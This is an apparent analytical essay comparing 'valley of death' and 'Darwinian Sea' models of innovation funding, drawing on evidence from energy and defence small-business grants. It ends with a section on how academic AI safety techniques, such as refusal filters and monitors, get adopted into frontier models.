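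Ford and colleagues also assume that public money stops at the end of stage 1. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, work backwards through a longer sequence and ask when a project should move from a university to a company. University research is cheaper because scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing their own work. Companies can tell scientists what to work on, which matters more as the payoff gets closer. In one example with eight stages, the best plan keeps the first three in a university. Moving the project after one stage, as soon as a company will take it, cuts the chance of success from 7.8% to 4.4%, because the company hires fewer scientists for the early work than a university would. The best time to move a project varies and need not be the end of basic research. A university that took the $45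 million project through stage 2 could find an investor willing to pay for stage 3.

The model probably overstates the losses in the valley because it treats research as a one-way sequence in which a stalled project is worth nothing. In practice, research loops back and branches, and Arrow considered information the main input to further invention, apart from the inventor's talent. A result that nobody develops may still save another team years of work.

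In energy, the valley may have a different cause. Hartley and Medlock (2017), in *The Valley of Death for New Energy Technologies*, note that the owners of fossil fuel plants have already paid for them and will keep running them as long as the price of energy covers their operating costs. This keeps the price below the full cost of a new technology. In their model, solved with figures meant to resemble the world economy of 2008, the price took almost 88 years to cover that cost, although some investment in the technology was worthwhile from the beginning. Their account concerns the late gap, at commercial scale, so it does not contradict Ford and colleagues' explanation of the middle stage, but it makes a stalled energy project weak evidence for that explanation.

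Ford and colleagues suggested testing the model by comparing industries, because some depend on public research much more than others. They mention that people generally think the pharmaceutical industry has no valley. This seems to conflict with their model, since many important innovations in that industry began as publicly funded research, as Aghion and colleagues note. The two are consistent if drug patents let companies keep enough of the value to make stage 2 worth paying for. In that case, the amount of public research alone does not predict a valley, so a fair test would also have to measure how much of an invention's value its backers can keep.

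## The Darwinian Sea as a contest among many actors

In Ford and colleagues' model, investors know what a project is worth before they spend anything on it. Branscomb and Auerswald, by contrast, think that inventors and investors in the middle stage rarely have enough information to judge a project, and often struggle even to discuss it with each other.

Branscomb and Auerswald disliked the image of a valley of death because it suggests barren ground. They pictured a sea of "big fish and little fish contending" between research on one shore and business on the other, where "the creative, the agile, the persistent" survive. In a lecture published as *Where Do High Tech Commercial Innovations Come From?* (Branscomb, 2004), Branscomb added sharks to the image. He also warned against joining the two shores with rigid, continuous institutions, which he thought would produce something like the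 Soviet economy.

Much of the evidence comes from three workshops that the pair held in 2001 with investors, research managers, entrepreneurs, officials and academics. Some participants had won Advanced Technology Program awards, and others were the pair's personal contacts. Their stories illustrate the problems well but don't show how common those problems are.

### Three challenges

Branscomb and Auerswald name three challenges that a project meets in the sea: motivation, trust and finance.

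After the inventor has shown that the idea works, years of costly research may remain, and few academic scientists or the agencies that fund them have much motivation to pursue it. The work also involves repeating earlier steps. As Branscomb explained, adapting an idea to a manufacturing process tends to change what the product does. That changes who might buy it, and a different market may call for a different design and so a different manufacturing process.

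Affymetrix, the DNA chip company, dealt with this by letting its scientists remain partly academic. They could bring research grants with them or apply for new ones, and Kenneth Nussbacher told the workshop in Palo Alto that this helped the company recruit the best people. Steve Fodor, who led the work behind the chips, at first did not want to leave academic research. He changed his mind because he would be able to work with leading academics and have company money for his research.

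Technologists and the investors or managers who fund them find it hard to trust each other because they have different knowledge and face different risks. The technologist knows what is feasible and risks their reputation. The investor or manager knows how products reach the market, is usually risking other people's money, and may have to take the technical details on faith. At General Electric, the head of the medical business wanted to stop work on the amorphous silicon X-ray detector. Bruce Griffing and his boss went over his head to Jack Welch, who ran the company. Griffing believed the appeal would have failed without their federal research contracts, which showed Welch that outsiders were willing to put money into the project.

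Arden Bement, who later became director of NIST, cautioned that some companies involve managers from start to finish. The problem extends beyond American companies, though. *Into the valley of death: research to innovation* (2013), an article on drug development in Britain, the European Union and the United States, called cooperation between universities and industry "still far from perfect".

On finance, Branscomb and Auerswald largely agree with the valley model. Gerald Adolph, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, said that a project gets into trouble when it has become expensive enough for managers to ask what they will get for the money, but it is too early for the team to answer. By this account, the team's inability to answer matters as much as the expense.

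### Four claims in one image

The Darwinian Sea combines four claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others:

1. Many people and organisations take part in the middle stage.
2. Money is only one of several things in short supply there.
3. Projects reach use by different routes.
4. The fittest projects survive.

### Many actors

Affymetrix shows how many backers one project can have. It had grants from the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, and a consortium it set up won $31.5 million from the Advanced Technology Program. It also developed a scanner with Hewlett-Packard and did work for the drug company Glaxo. All of this happened before or soon after its first sales.

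Branscomb and Auerswald's estimate of early-stage spending is the best evidence for the country as a whole. They took the 1998 total for each source of money and worked out what fraction might have gone to this stage, once with strict assumptions and once with generous ones.

| Source | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | $1.7 billion (31%) | $16.8 billion (45%) |
| Angel investors | $1.5 billion (28%) | $10.0 billion (27%) |
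| Federal government | $1.4 billion (26%) | $7.3 billion (19%) |
| Venture capital | $0.4 billion (7%) | $0.8 billion (2%) |
| Universities | $0.2 billion (4%) | $1.8 billion (5%) |
| State governments | $0.2 billion (4%) | $0.8 billion (2%) |
| Total | $5.4 billion | $37.5 billion |

The corporate figures relied heavily on judgement. The lower figure rests on the assumptions that the 200 companies with the largest research budgets spent 9.4% of them in central laboratories, an average from a small sample, and that 15% of that money went to early-stage work, which was Branscomb's conjecture from his time at IBM. The upper figure includes half of all corporate basic research and a third of applied research. The later interview study for NIST put corporate spending at $13.2 billion in 2000, but this is probably too high because the companies in its sample were unusually research-intensive.

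Branscomb and Auerswald trust the shares more than the totals because the shares look similar in both columns. But the shares look similar partly because they loosened all the assumptions together. Corporations supply only 8% of the money if the lower figure is right for them and the upper figure is right for everyone else, and 82% in the reverse case.

The lower figure for angels, $1.5 billion, also seems to contain a mistake. It starts from an estimate that angels in Silicon Valley invest $200 million to $300 million a year. Branscomb and Auerswald assume that this is 30% of the national total and that two-thirds of the money goes to companies developing technology products. Those assumptions give $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion. That range would put angels level with venture capital or slightly ahead of it. Hans Severiens, who founded a Silicon Valley investment group called the Band of Angels,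 also doubted that angels could fill the gap. He said his members wanted a large return soon and "don't really play there very much".

Venture capital's share stays below a fifth however one combines the figures, even with the smaller amount for angel investors, but the ranking of the three large sources is much less certain. The Advanced Technology Program, which had paid for the study, had an interest in the federal share. It quoted that share as 21% to 25% in a fact sheet, *ATP Award Important for Early Stage Technology Development*, to support the case for its own awards.

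The country as a whole has many actors, but a particular inventor may have access to only a few. Branscomb reported that four states received two-thirds of all venture capital in 1999, and that angel investors and venture capitalists like to invest within about an hour's drive of their offices. He also cited 1982 figures showing 57 innovations for every 100 patents in San Jose but only 0.3 in Albany and Schenectady. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since General Electric had its main research laboratory near Schenectady and could patent an invention there but launch the product elsewhere. Even so, an inventor in a city with few investors may find as little support in the middle stage as the valley model suggests.

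### Several scarcities

People at the workshops broadly agreed that time, information and skilled people were as scarce as cash. Jeff Sohl, who studies angel investors at the University of New Hampshire, said investors told him they had capital and could find plenty of laundromats and dry cleaners, but lacked good projects. He concluded that the funding gap had become "more of an information gap".

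Inventors may be unable to find money even while investors are unable to find projects. Suppose one investor in fifty understands a new material well enough to judge it, and the inventor has time to meet ten investors chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them understands the material is about 18%. The others may have plenty of money but no good way to tell this project from a bad one. Giving them more money would not help much, because few people can judge both a new technology and a market that does not exist yet.

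The Band of Angels was one attempt to bring such people together. About a hundred investors met for a monthly dinner, where an entrepreneur had thirty minutes to talk to them. Branscomb thought this worked because the members had experience with different technologies and markets, so two or three could combine their knowledge and invest together.

Sohl's evidence has two weaknesses. He was speaking in early 2001, when investors still had plenty of money from the technology boom. Venture capital spending fell from over $100 billion in 2000 to $37 billion in 2001, and Branscomb and Auerswald concede that the timing may have made information seem unusually important. It is also unclear what investors mean by a good project. In the earlier example, no investor would take on the project with a private value of $45 million, even with full information. An investor who turns down many such projects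 will complain of a shortage of good ones, but better information would not change those decisions.

If a credible outside opinion released money for a project without changing its prospects, that would be stronger evidence of an information gap. Griffing's story fits this, as does one from Hylan Lyon of Marlow Industries, which makes cooling devices. Lyon said that winning several Small Business Innovation Research awards convinced his own senior managers that his team was credible. But in both cases the opinion came with federal money, so we can't tell whether the opinion or the money made the difference.

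Complementary assets, the other things that must exist before anyone can use an invention, can be scarce too. BP Solar had to develop its own production equipment, which added time and cost. Richard Spitzer of Integrated Magnetoelectronics tried borrowing and sharing equipment, but found it very slow and not good enough for making working prototypes. Some products need an asset far too large for one company to supply. A hydrogen car, for example, needs a network of filling stations, and Branscomb and Auerswald thought the government might have to intervene.

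Besides money and equipment, an innovation may need the agreement of the people it affects. Kline and Rosenberg point out that container shipping needed only simple changes to ships and docks, and that the main obstacle was union resistance.

Large companies already have money, factories and customers, yet the NIST study reports that they struggle with radical ideas, even ones meant for markets they already serve. A new product may not fit the existing production process, or may require a different business model. The development team may lack the technical knowledge, and managers may worry that the new product will make their current products obsolete. These obstacles are good evidence that a well-funded company can still fail to use an invention.

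### No fixed path

Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model is a more exact version of the claim that projects take different routes. Its central chain runs from a potential market to an invention or outline design, then to detailed design and testing, then to redesign and production, and finally to distribution. Information also flows backwards between neighbouring steps and from users to earlier steps. Research runs alongside the chain rather than only starting it. When designers meet a problem, they try existing knowledge first and turn to new research only if that fails.

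This explains how a well-funded project can go wrong, for example because the designers never hear what users think. But the model describes how information moves within a single innovation and leaves out competition between projects for backers, so it supports the claim about routes but not the claim about survival. *How to improve Kline and Rosenberg's chain-linked model of innovation*, by Micaëlli, Forest and colleagues, later used the model as the starting point for a more consistent account of innovation as a system.

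Ellwood, Williams and Egan (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Crossing the valley of death: Five underlying innovation processes*, which draws on six technology projects. They used action research, in which researchers work alongside the people they study. Earlier studies, they argued, had either implied a linear progression or given too much weight to the intermediaries who channel government support. They concluded that a project has to complete five distinct innovation processes to cross the valley, but can take more than one pathway.

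This is a compromise between the two images, because every project has the same work to do but the routes vary. Six projects are too few to establish that all five processes are always necessary. The variety of routes is consistent with the valley model, since a project can run out of money on any of them.

Branscomb and Auerswald go further and say that the disorder of the sea is "probably necessary". They rely partly on Robert Frosch, a former head of research at General Motors, who argued that researchers need to be close both to other researchers and to the people who run the business. No organisation can fully provide both. Frosch may well be right, but his argument shows only that no arrangement is perfect, and some could still lose fewer good projects than others.

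### Survival by fitness

If a project's fitness means only that it survived, then the claim that the fittest survive is true by definition and explains nothing. Biologists avoid this problem by using an animal's traits to predict how well it will do in a given environment. A similar test for inventions would be to rate projects before anybody knew the outcome, then check whether the higher-rated ones were more likely to reach use.

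Branscomb and Auerswald do not offer such a rating. They name creativity, agility and persistence, which are qualities of the people behind a project more than of the invention. A persistent champion might get a mediocre idea to market while a better idea fails because its inventor gave up.

A project's fitness also depends on when it looks for money. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems said in July 2001 that investors had funded even bad ideas a couple of years earlier, but had since overcorrected and were refusing good ones. Projects did compete for money during the boom, but the competition did not select very well. Venture capital firms and the stock market put about $1.2 billion into two online grocers, Webvan and HomeGrocer. Webvan bought HomeGrocer and then went bankrupt in 2001.

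The most plausible definition of fitness is the backer's expected profit. This depends on value capture, the share of an invention's benefits that its owner can keep. Adolph's example was a treatment that stops fabric from staining. A fibre maker selling it for carpets has only a carpet company between itself and the shops, and carpet companies tend to have weak brands. In clothing, there may be three to five companies between the fibre maker and the shops, and each can take part of the profit. The treatment could be equally useful in both markets and still be a much better investment in carpets.

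General Electric made a similar choice with amorphous silicon. It stayed out of displays for consumer electronics because it expected low profit margins. Aerospace customers needed high-performance displays in small numbers, so a factory to supply them would cost less. This was a sensible business decision, based on profit and cost rather than on which use would benefit the most people.

Selection of this kind favours private value, and social value only to the extent that the two coincide. Kline and Rosenberg cite a study of 17 innovations in which the median return to society was about 56% and the median private return was about 25% before tax. Projects with a large social return but a very poor private one are probably missing from that sample, because it includes only projects that somebody chose to complete. WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports that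 complex technologies that are slow and expensive to prove have received relatively less capital in recent years, although society greatly needs them. A safety technique could be in the same position if most of the harm it prevents would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

So a project's survival or failure is weak evidence of whether it was the best one for society. But the word "Darwinian" makes it easy to read Branscomb and Auerswald's model as a defence of whatever the market selects, which is roughly how Ferguson used it.

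### How far the two models conflict

The models overlap considerably, because a shortage of finance in the middle stage is one of the three challenges in the Darwinian Sea model. The Advanced Technology Program used both names for the same phase in its fact sheet. The models are compatible, since money, information, trust and equipment can all be scarce in the middle stage.

The two models conflict if the valley model means that money is the only important thing projects lack. Funding more projects should then be enough to bring many more of them into use. If the sea model is right, money alone will be enough only for projects that lack nothing else, and many of the others will stall later because they lack a partner, a piece of equipment or a customer.

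The sea model is harder to refute because it includes so many challenges. Any result of a grant fits the model, because the project's challenge can be identified afterward as finance if the grant helped or as something else if it didn't. To test the model, someone has to say beforehand which shortage is holding a project back.

An award that carries prestige but very little money would be one such test. If cash is the main shortage, the award should make little difference to whether private investors back the winner. It could make a large difference if investors mainly lack information and trust the people who chose the winner. An unpublicized grant would test the opposite case, since it funds the work but gives investors no information until the results are in.

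## What grants to energy firms show about the two models

A grant gives a firm money but leaves most of its other problems unsolved, so studying grants is a good way to find out how much the money matters. Much of the best evidence comes from energy start-ups, because the US Department of Energy ranks the small firms that apply for its grants.

### Where the predictions differ

Under both models, some grants should help. If money is the only important obstacle, grants for the middle stage should raise survival broadly, and larger grants should do more than small ones. If money is one of several obstacles, the effect should vary by firm, depending on what investors know about it, where it is and whether anybody wants to buy the result.

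| Question | If money is the only important obstacle | If money is one of several |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms benefit? | Most firms that are short of cash | Mainly those that already have the other things they need |
| Does a larger grant do more? | Yes, until the project is fully paid for | Only if the firm still lacks cash more than anything else |
| Where do grants do most? | Where private investors are scarce | Where investors and partners are close by |
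| Does an award without money help? | No | Yes, if investors trust the judges |
| Does a likely customer matter? | Not much | A good deal |

Firms with little cash should gain more from a grant under both models, so finding that they do doesn't help us choose between the two. A firm's survival is also hard to interpret because, as Hargadon points out, public money can keep a weak company going.

### Firms just above and below the line

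Comparing all the winners of a grant with all the losers is misleading, because officials try to pick the better firms. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) deals with this by using regression discontinuity. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, could see the department's confidential rankings because she was an unpaid employee of the department.

Suppose officials rank ten firms and the programme can afford two grants. The second firm gets a grant and the third does not, though the two may be almost equally good. We can't learn much from one pair, since either firm could have been lucky. But if firms just above the cutoff do much better on average than those just below it over hundreds of competitions, the grant is probably the reason.

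The method fails if officials can rank a favoured firm just high enough to win an award. Here they ranked the firms without knowing how many awards there would be, and a separate office then set the number. Howell also checked that firms on either side of the cutoff had similar ages, patents and past investment.

The grants came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme. A Phase 1 grant of $150,000 pays for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. An earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reports that winning one raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. That is roughly one extra venture-backed firm for every eleven grants, which together total about $1.7 million. More than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. The grant also raised the share of firms that ever earned revenue from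 52% to 63%.

The effect varied widely around this average. The grant raised the chance of venture capital by about 17 percentage points for firms less than three years old, but by less than 5 points for firms aged ten or more. It added 18 points in newer fields such as solar and wind, compared with 7 in established ones such as coal and gas. The effect was also larger in years when American venture funds were making fewer deals.

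Howell takes these differences as evidence that the firms were short of finance, and they probably were. But a young firm in a new field also has no record for investors to judge, so the same differences could come from investors' lack of information.

She considered three ways in which the grant might work:

- **Certification.** Investors treat the award as a sign of quality.
- **Cash in hand.** The firm needs less money from investors, so it is a better deal for them whatever it does with the grant.
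- **Prototyping.** The firm spends the grant on showing that its technology works.

Howell doubts the certification explanation because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well later, once she allowed for the effect of the grant itself. A sensible investor would therefore learn nothing from the award. Investors might have relied on it anyway, but nearly all of the thirty or so venture capitalists she interviewed said they didn't. If cash in hand were the explanation, the programme's much larger second grant should have had a bigger effect. It did not, which leaves prototyping as the remaining explanation.

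Her example is Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes electricity from ocean waves. It won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 to model and test its generator and mooring lines, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive, Rahul Shendure, said the testing helped raise the money.

These results partly support both models. The firms needed cash, as the valley model holds, and many would not have found investors without it. But they needed it mostly to produce evidence, and the investors who came in afterwards had money all along. This is close to what Branscomb and Auerswald describe, and it resembles Ford and colleagues' simulation, in which public money at one stage brings in private money at the next.

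The evidence on survival is less clear. The 2014 version found no robust effect, but Howell's later summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, lists survival among the outcomes that Phase 1 grants increased.

Howell's results cannot show whether the extra venture capital came at the expense of firms that never applied. A firm can also raise venture capital without anyone ending up using its technology. For many grant winners, venture capital is an odd measure of success anyway. In *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) assembled data on 10,603 small businesses that had received one of these grants or early venture money, and hardly any had received both.

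### The million-dollar grant

Phase 1 winners can apply for a Phase 2 grant of about $1 million, which pays for two years of further development and demonstration. In Branscomb and Auerswald's scheme, Phase 1 falls under proof of concept and Phase 2 under the middle stage. The valley model therefore predicts that the Phase 2 grant matters more.

Howell found that the Phase 2 grant had little measurable effect. She estimated that it changed a firm's chance of raising venture capital by between roughly zero and minus 4 percentage points. In a report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), she found no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages either, although Phase 1 grants had raised employment by about 19% and revenue by 15%. The Phase 2 grant did double the number of patents, weighted by how often later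 patents cited them, but its effect per dollar was still much smaller than that of Phase 1.

Her main explanation is that many of the best firms did not apply for Phase 2. The 37% of Phase 1 winners that never applied were the firms that investors liked most.

| What the Phase 1 winner did | Share that raised venture capital within two years of the Phase 1 grant |
|---|---|
| Did not apply for Phase 2 | 19% |
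| Applied and lost | 9% |
| Applied and won | 8% |

Phase 2 money usually arrives almost two years after the first grant, so these figures mostly describe the firms before that money could have affected them.

Firms told Howell that the paperwork was hardly worth doing once they had private money. An application can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. The rules also excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. A firm that learned from its prototype that it should sell to a different market might therefore lose its chance of a grant, though Branscomb describes such changes as a normal part of development.

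The weak result means that this grant mostly reached firms that had failed to attract investors, and that the money did not make them much more attractive. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such firms lack only cash, but it does not mean that a million dollars is useless in the middle stage.

The evidence is also weaker for Phase 2 than for Phase 1. Each Phase 2 competition had few applicants, so for the 2019 report Howell compared winners with losers without adjusting for rank. This should have made the grant look better than it was. Her estimates of the effect on venture capital are imprecise, and the true effect could be as high as 12 points. Even then, a dollar spent on Phase 1 would do at least five times as much as a dollar spent on Phase 2.

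Investors might also back Phase 1 winners partly because a Phase 2 grant could follow. Howell points out that 55% of the firms that raised venture capital within two years never applied for a Phase 2 grant. Investors were therefore unlikely to be counting on the second grant, but some may have valued it as a fallback.

A European programme produced nearly the opposite result. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) used regression discontinuity to study grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million to small firms in more than 40 countries. The grants more than doubled the chance of later private equity investment, and winners grew faster and failed less often. The same programme's €50,000 grants had no effect on firms' performance.

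This is the best evidence here for the valley model, and it rules out any general claim that small grants work and large ones don't. One possible reason for the difference is that European firms could apply for the large grant directly, so the strongest firms had less opportunity to drop out first.

The European programme also gave a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, to firms whose proposals met the quality standard but went unfunded because the budget had run out. The seal was meant to impress other funders, but firms with it did no better than other firms that missed the grant. Either a trusted opinion was not enough, or investors did not trust this one, which came from experts who had read a 30-page proposal. Better information may still have mattered, because the extra investment went mainly to grant winners that patented something after the competition and so had new results to show.

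### Patents without better business

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the Energy Department, funds risky research. Its staff manage projects closely, help with commercialisation and can stop work that is going badly. An ARPA-E award therefore comes with some of the expertise and contacts that Hargadon thought start-ups needed more than cash.

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compares them with three groups: applicants that ARPA-E turned down but publicly encouraged, start-ups funded by the US Department of Energy's renewable energy office, and other clean technology start-ups. The full sample had 1,287 firms, all founded between 2005 and 2010.

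After their awards, the ARPA-E firms filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. Neither the rejected applicants nor the firms funded by the renewable energy office had this advantage, which suggests that public money alone does not explain it. But Goldstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the ARPA-E firms and other clean technology start-ups in venture capital up to 2017, survival up to 2019, or whether they were acquired or went public.

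With only 25 firms, "no significant difference" is a weak finding. ARPA-E firms very likely had a real advantage in patenting, where the plausible range was 1.5 to 3.2 times the rate of similar firms. For venture capital, the central estimate in the closest comparison was that they raised nearly twice as much as similar firms, but the plausible range ran from 30% less to five times as much. The award could therefore have done nothing for these firms' finances or a great deal.

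Rejected applicants raised venture capital at around a tenth of the rate of other clean technology firms. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts unusually risky projects and the award lifts the winners back to the average, or perhaps its staff picked the better firms. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had already raised venture capital, against 18% of the rejected firms. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for whatever else the staff saw in the proposals. ARPA-E did not score applicants in a way that allowed Howell's method.

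David Danielson, a former ARPA-E official who had become an investor, raised other objections in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020). He said the study had missed $230 million of venture capital and left out companies that grew out of ARPA-E's university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein answered that she had included only companies that existed when they won the award, to compare similar companies. That is a fair way to measure what an award does for a start-up, but it leaves out one of the main ways university research reaches the market.

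If the business result is right, it fits the sea model somewhat better than the valley model, because money and technical help led to inventions but not to better businesses. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, blamed a lack of demand, which he thought a carbon tax or government purchasing could create. "Anyone who wants to create something needs a place to sell," he told the magazine. But Goldstein and colleagues also call for more money for demonstration projects, and their data cannot distinguish a shortage of customers from a shortage of late-stage capital.

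Full-scale projects give a rough idea of how much a technology's surroundings can matter. Physics Today reported that of five government-backed attempts to capture carbon at fossil fuel plants, only the smallest succeeded. Five large solar plants built with $4.6 billion of federal loan guarantees were all still running in 2020. Solar power had also benefited from decades of research funding, tax credits and steady policy. Support for carbon capture had been inconsistent, but the projects also had technical problems, so money and policy don't explain the whole difference.

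### Places with and without investors

Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, studied firms that won small-business grants from across the government in the programme's early years. Over a decade, the winners grew significantly faster than similar firms without grants and were more likely to attract venture capital. But only winners in regions with substantial venture capital activity outperformed similar firms, and firms that won several awards did no better than firms that won one.

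Both findings are evidence against the idea that firms only lack money. If grants worked by replacing missing investors, they should have helped most where investors were scarce, and several grants should have helped more than one did. The regional result fits the sea model, in which a firm also needs people nearby who can judge its work and help it grow.

Lerner's data also fit the valley model, since a region without investors is short of money too, and a single grant may have moved firms there only a little further into the valley. He compared winners with matched firms rather than with firms that narrowly missed a grant, so he cannot rule out that officials chose firms that would have grown anyway. Howell notes that Wallsten, using data from the same period, found that the grants displaced private money.

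Her own study supports Lerner on location. Phase 1 energy grants had larger effects in cities with a lot of venture capital for the size of their economy. She calls this a puzzle because the grants also had larger effects in years when venture capital was scarce. She found little support for two explanations that Lerner had suggested. One was that powerful members of Congress steer grants to weak firms in the areas they represent, but their influence on awards was very small. The other was that firms that live off grants cluster in places without investors, but she found almost no relationship between where these firms and investors are located.

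Howell's results may fit together because a good prototype can still win over local investors in a bad year, but a city without investors has none to persuade. She warns that so few firms in those cities raise venture capital that the effect there is hard to measure. In Europe, Santoleri and colleagues found larger benefits in less developed regions, perhaps because a grant of a million euros or more makes a firm less dependent on local investors.

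### A likely customer

The US Air Force runs its own version of the small-business programme. In its conventional competitions, it asks for something specific, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. A conventional Phase 1 award was worth $150,000 and lasted nine months, while an open one was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months.

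*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms just above and below the award cutoff in both kinds of competition. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside the programme by about 11 percentage points. The military cannot use a firm's grant-funded technology without such a contract, so these contracts are a closer measure of actual use than venture capital is. The open award also raised the chance of venture capital by about 12 points and the chance of a patent by about 9. Conventional awards were three times as large but raised none of these chances, and they seem only to have made firms more likely to win more conventional awards.

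Among 507 firms that had previously entered conventional competitions, winning an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that the difference wasn't only due to open competitions attracting younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley. Conventional competitions with looser instructions also led to more patenting than those with narrow ones.

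Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked because firms knew of useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. A winner spent its three months looking for a part of the Air Force that might buy its product, and could then show investors that a very large customer was interested.

This is the strongest result for the sea model, because the smaller award had a larger effect and the likely reason is information about demand. The amount of money seems to have mattered little even within the open programme. Results were much the same when one round paid $75,000 instead of $50,000, and Phase 2 awards had no detectable effect.

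The study does not show that the $50,000 was unnecessary, since every firm that won an open competition received it. The estimates are also imprecise, and the data link contracts to firms rather than inventions, so a later contract may not involve the technology that the award paid for. Few industries have a single buyer as rich as the American military, and an open competition might achieve less where nobody can place a large order.

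The Energy Department does not normally buy what its grant winners make, so demand of this kind does not explain its results. Howell and colleagues suggest that the department's Phase 1 grants worked because their topics are broad, often covering a whole field such as geothermal energy, and because more of the winners are new. In 2019, about half had won nothing in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

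### After the second grant

The programme lapsed for more than six months before Congress renewed it in April 2026. Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern took part in National Academies reviews of five agencies' grants. Drawing on those reviews in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), they conclude that the grants work, but in different ways at different agencies. They think the hardest part often comes after Phase 2, when the firm has to find a customer, an investor, a way through regulation or a larger system that can use its technology.

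This favours the sea model, but it is the judgement of people who want the programme made permanent, and their article does not test it. They also see repeat winners differently from Howell and colleagues, arguing that a defence firm with many awards may have built up rare skills that the government needs.

Cohen, Feldman and Stern report that for every patent from a firm with an Energy Department grant, other firms and inventors produce three more by building on the work. Howell's 2014 paper found no effect of Phase 1 grants on how often others cited a firm's patents, and she took this as a sign that benefits to others were limited. If Cohen, Feldman and Stern are right, venture capital and revenue understate the social value of the grants.

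The 2026 law extends the grants until September 2031. It also calls for more training for the officials who buy technology from firms that have finished Phase 2.

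## What a safety technique needs to enter a frontier system

A small firm that wants the military to use its technology has to win a contract, but the inventor of a safety technique usually has nothing to sell. If a university team publishes a better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a frontier developer can build the method from the paper without paying the team. The team needs no factory or sales staff, and it may never need an investor.

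The valley of death model therefore doesn't apply directly, but somebody still has to find out whether the technique works on a much larger AI model and what it costs to run. An inventor who can't charge for the technique gains little from this work, except perhaps another paper, so the developer does most of it.

### From a paper to a deployed model

For an academic technique to protect users for long, six things usually have to happen:

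1. A team publishes a result, often on a small or open model.
2. Someone repeats the result at frontier scale.
3. Someone measures the cost in computing, delay, wrongly refused requests and lost capability.
4. Engineers fit the technique into the software that trains or serves the model.
5. Someone inside the company champions it.
6. The technique survives the move to the next generation of models.

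The order varies. A champion may be the reason anyone tries the technique at frontier scale in the first place.

Universities have the least trouble with the published result, because they can experiment on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques first developed on open models. It doesn't count the techniques that failed to make the move, so we don't know what share succeed.

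Outsiders find it harder to repeat a result at frontier scale, and how much harder depends on the technique. Anyone with a paid account can test a filter that reads only questions and answers. A monitor that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, needs much deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this "white-box" access, which also lets researchers retrain the model for their own tests. The paper warns that such access could help them reverse-engineer the model or recover its weights. This gives developers a commercial reason to refuse, so their own staff often have to do the replication.

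Small trials can make a technique's side effects look smaller than they are. Suppose a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right more than 97% of the time. But if only one real request in 100,000 is dangerous, then out of 100 million requests the filter stops 950 dangerous ones and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 105 wrong refusals for every dangerous request it stops. That ratio may be acceptable if the danger is a biological weapon but not if it is a rude joke. To calculate it, a researcher has to know what people actually ask the model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the companies have those records.

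Anthropic accepted the possibility of wrong refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that the system passed requests it flagged as risky, in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative, which meant some legitimate security work might also go to the older model. So a developer will sometimes tolerate many wrong refusals, at least when it thinks the risk is severe.

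Some techniques are much easier to install than others. A filter sits outside the model, so engineers can add or remove it without retraining the model. A method that changes how the model learns has to wait for a training run, where it competes with every other change the developer wants to make. Bengio and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use several safeguards in layers. A new technique therefore has to catch something the others miss. One that stops half of all attacks adds almost nothing if the existing filters already stop the same half.

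A champion inside the company can deal with many of these problems. In Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers, mentors from the company propose the projects. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic says this became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards. The example comes from an advertisement for the fellowship, and a fellow with a company mentor is not a typical academic. Still, it resembles Bruce Griffing's experience at General Electric, where his X-ray detector survived because he could appeal to the head of the company.

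Champions may also come from universities. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, but noted that researchers constantly move between the two. A technique could therefore enter a company with a new employee, without any joint paper to record the transfer.

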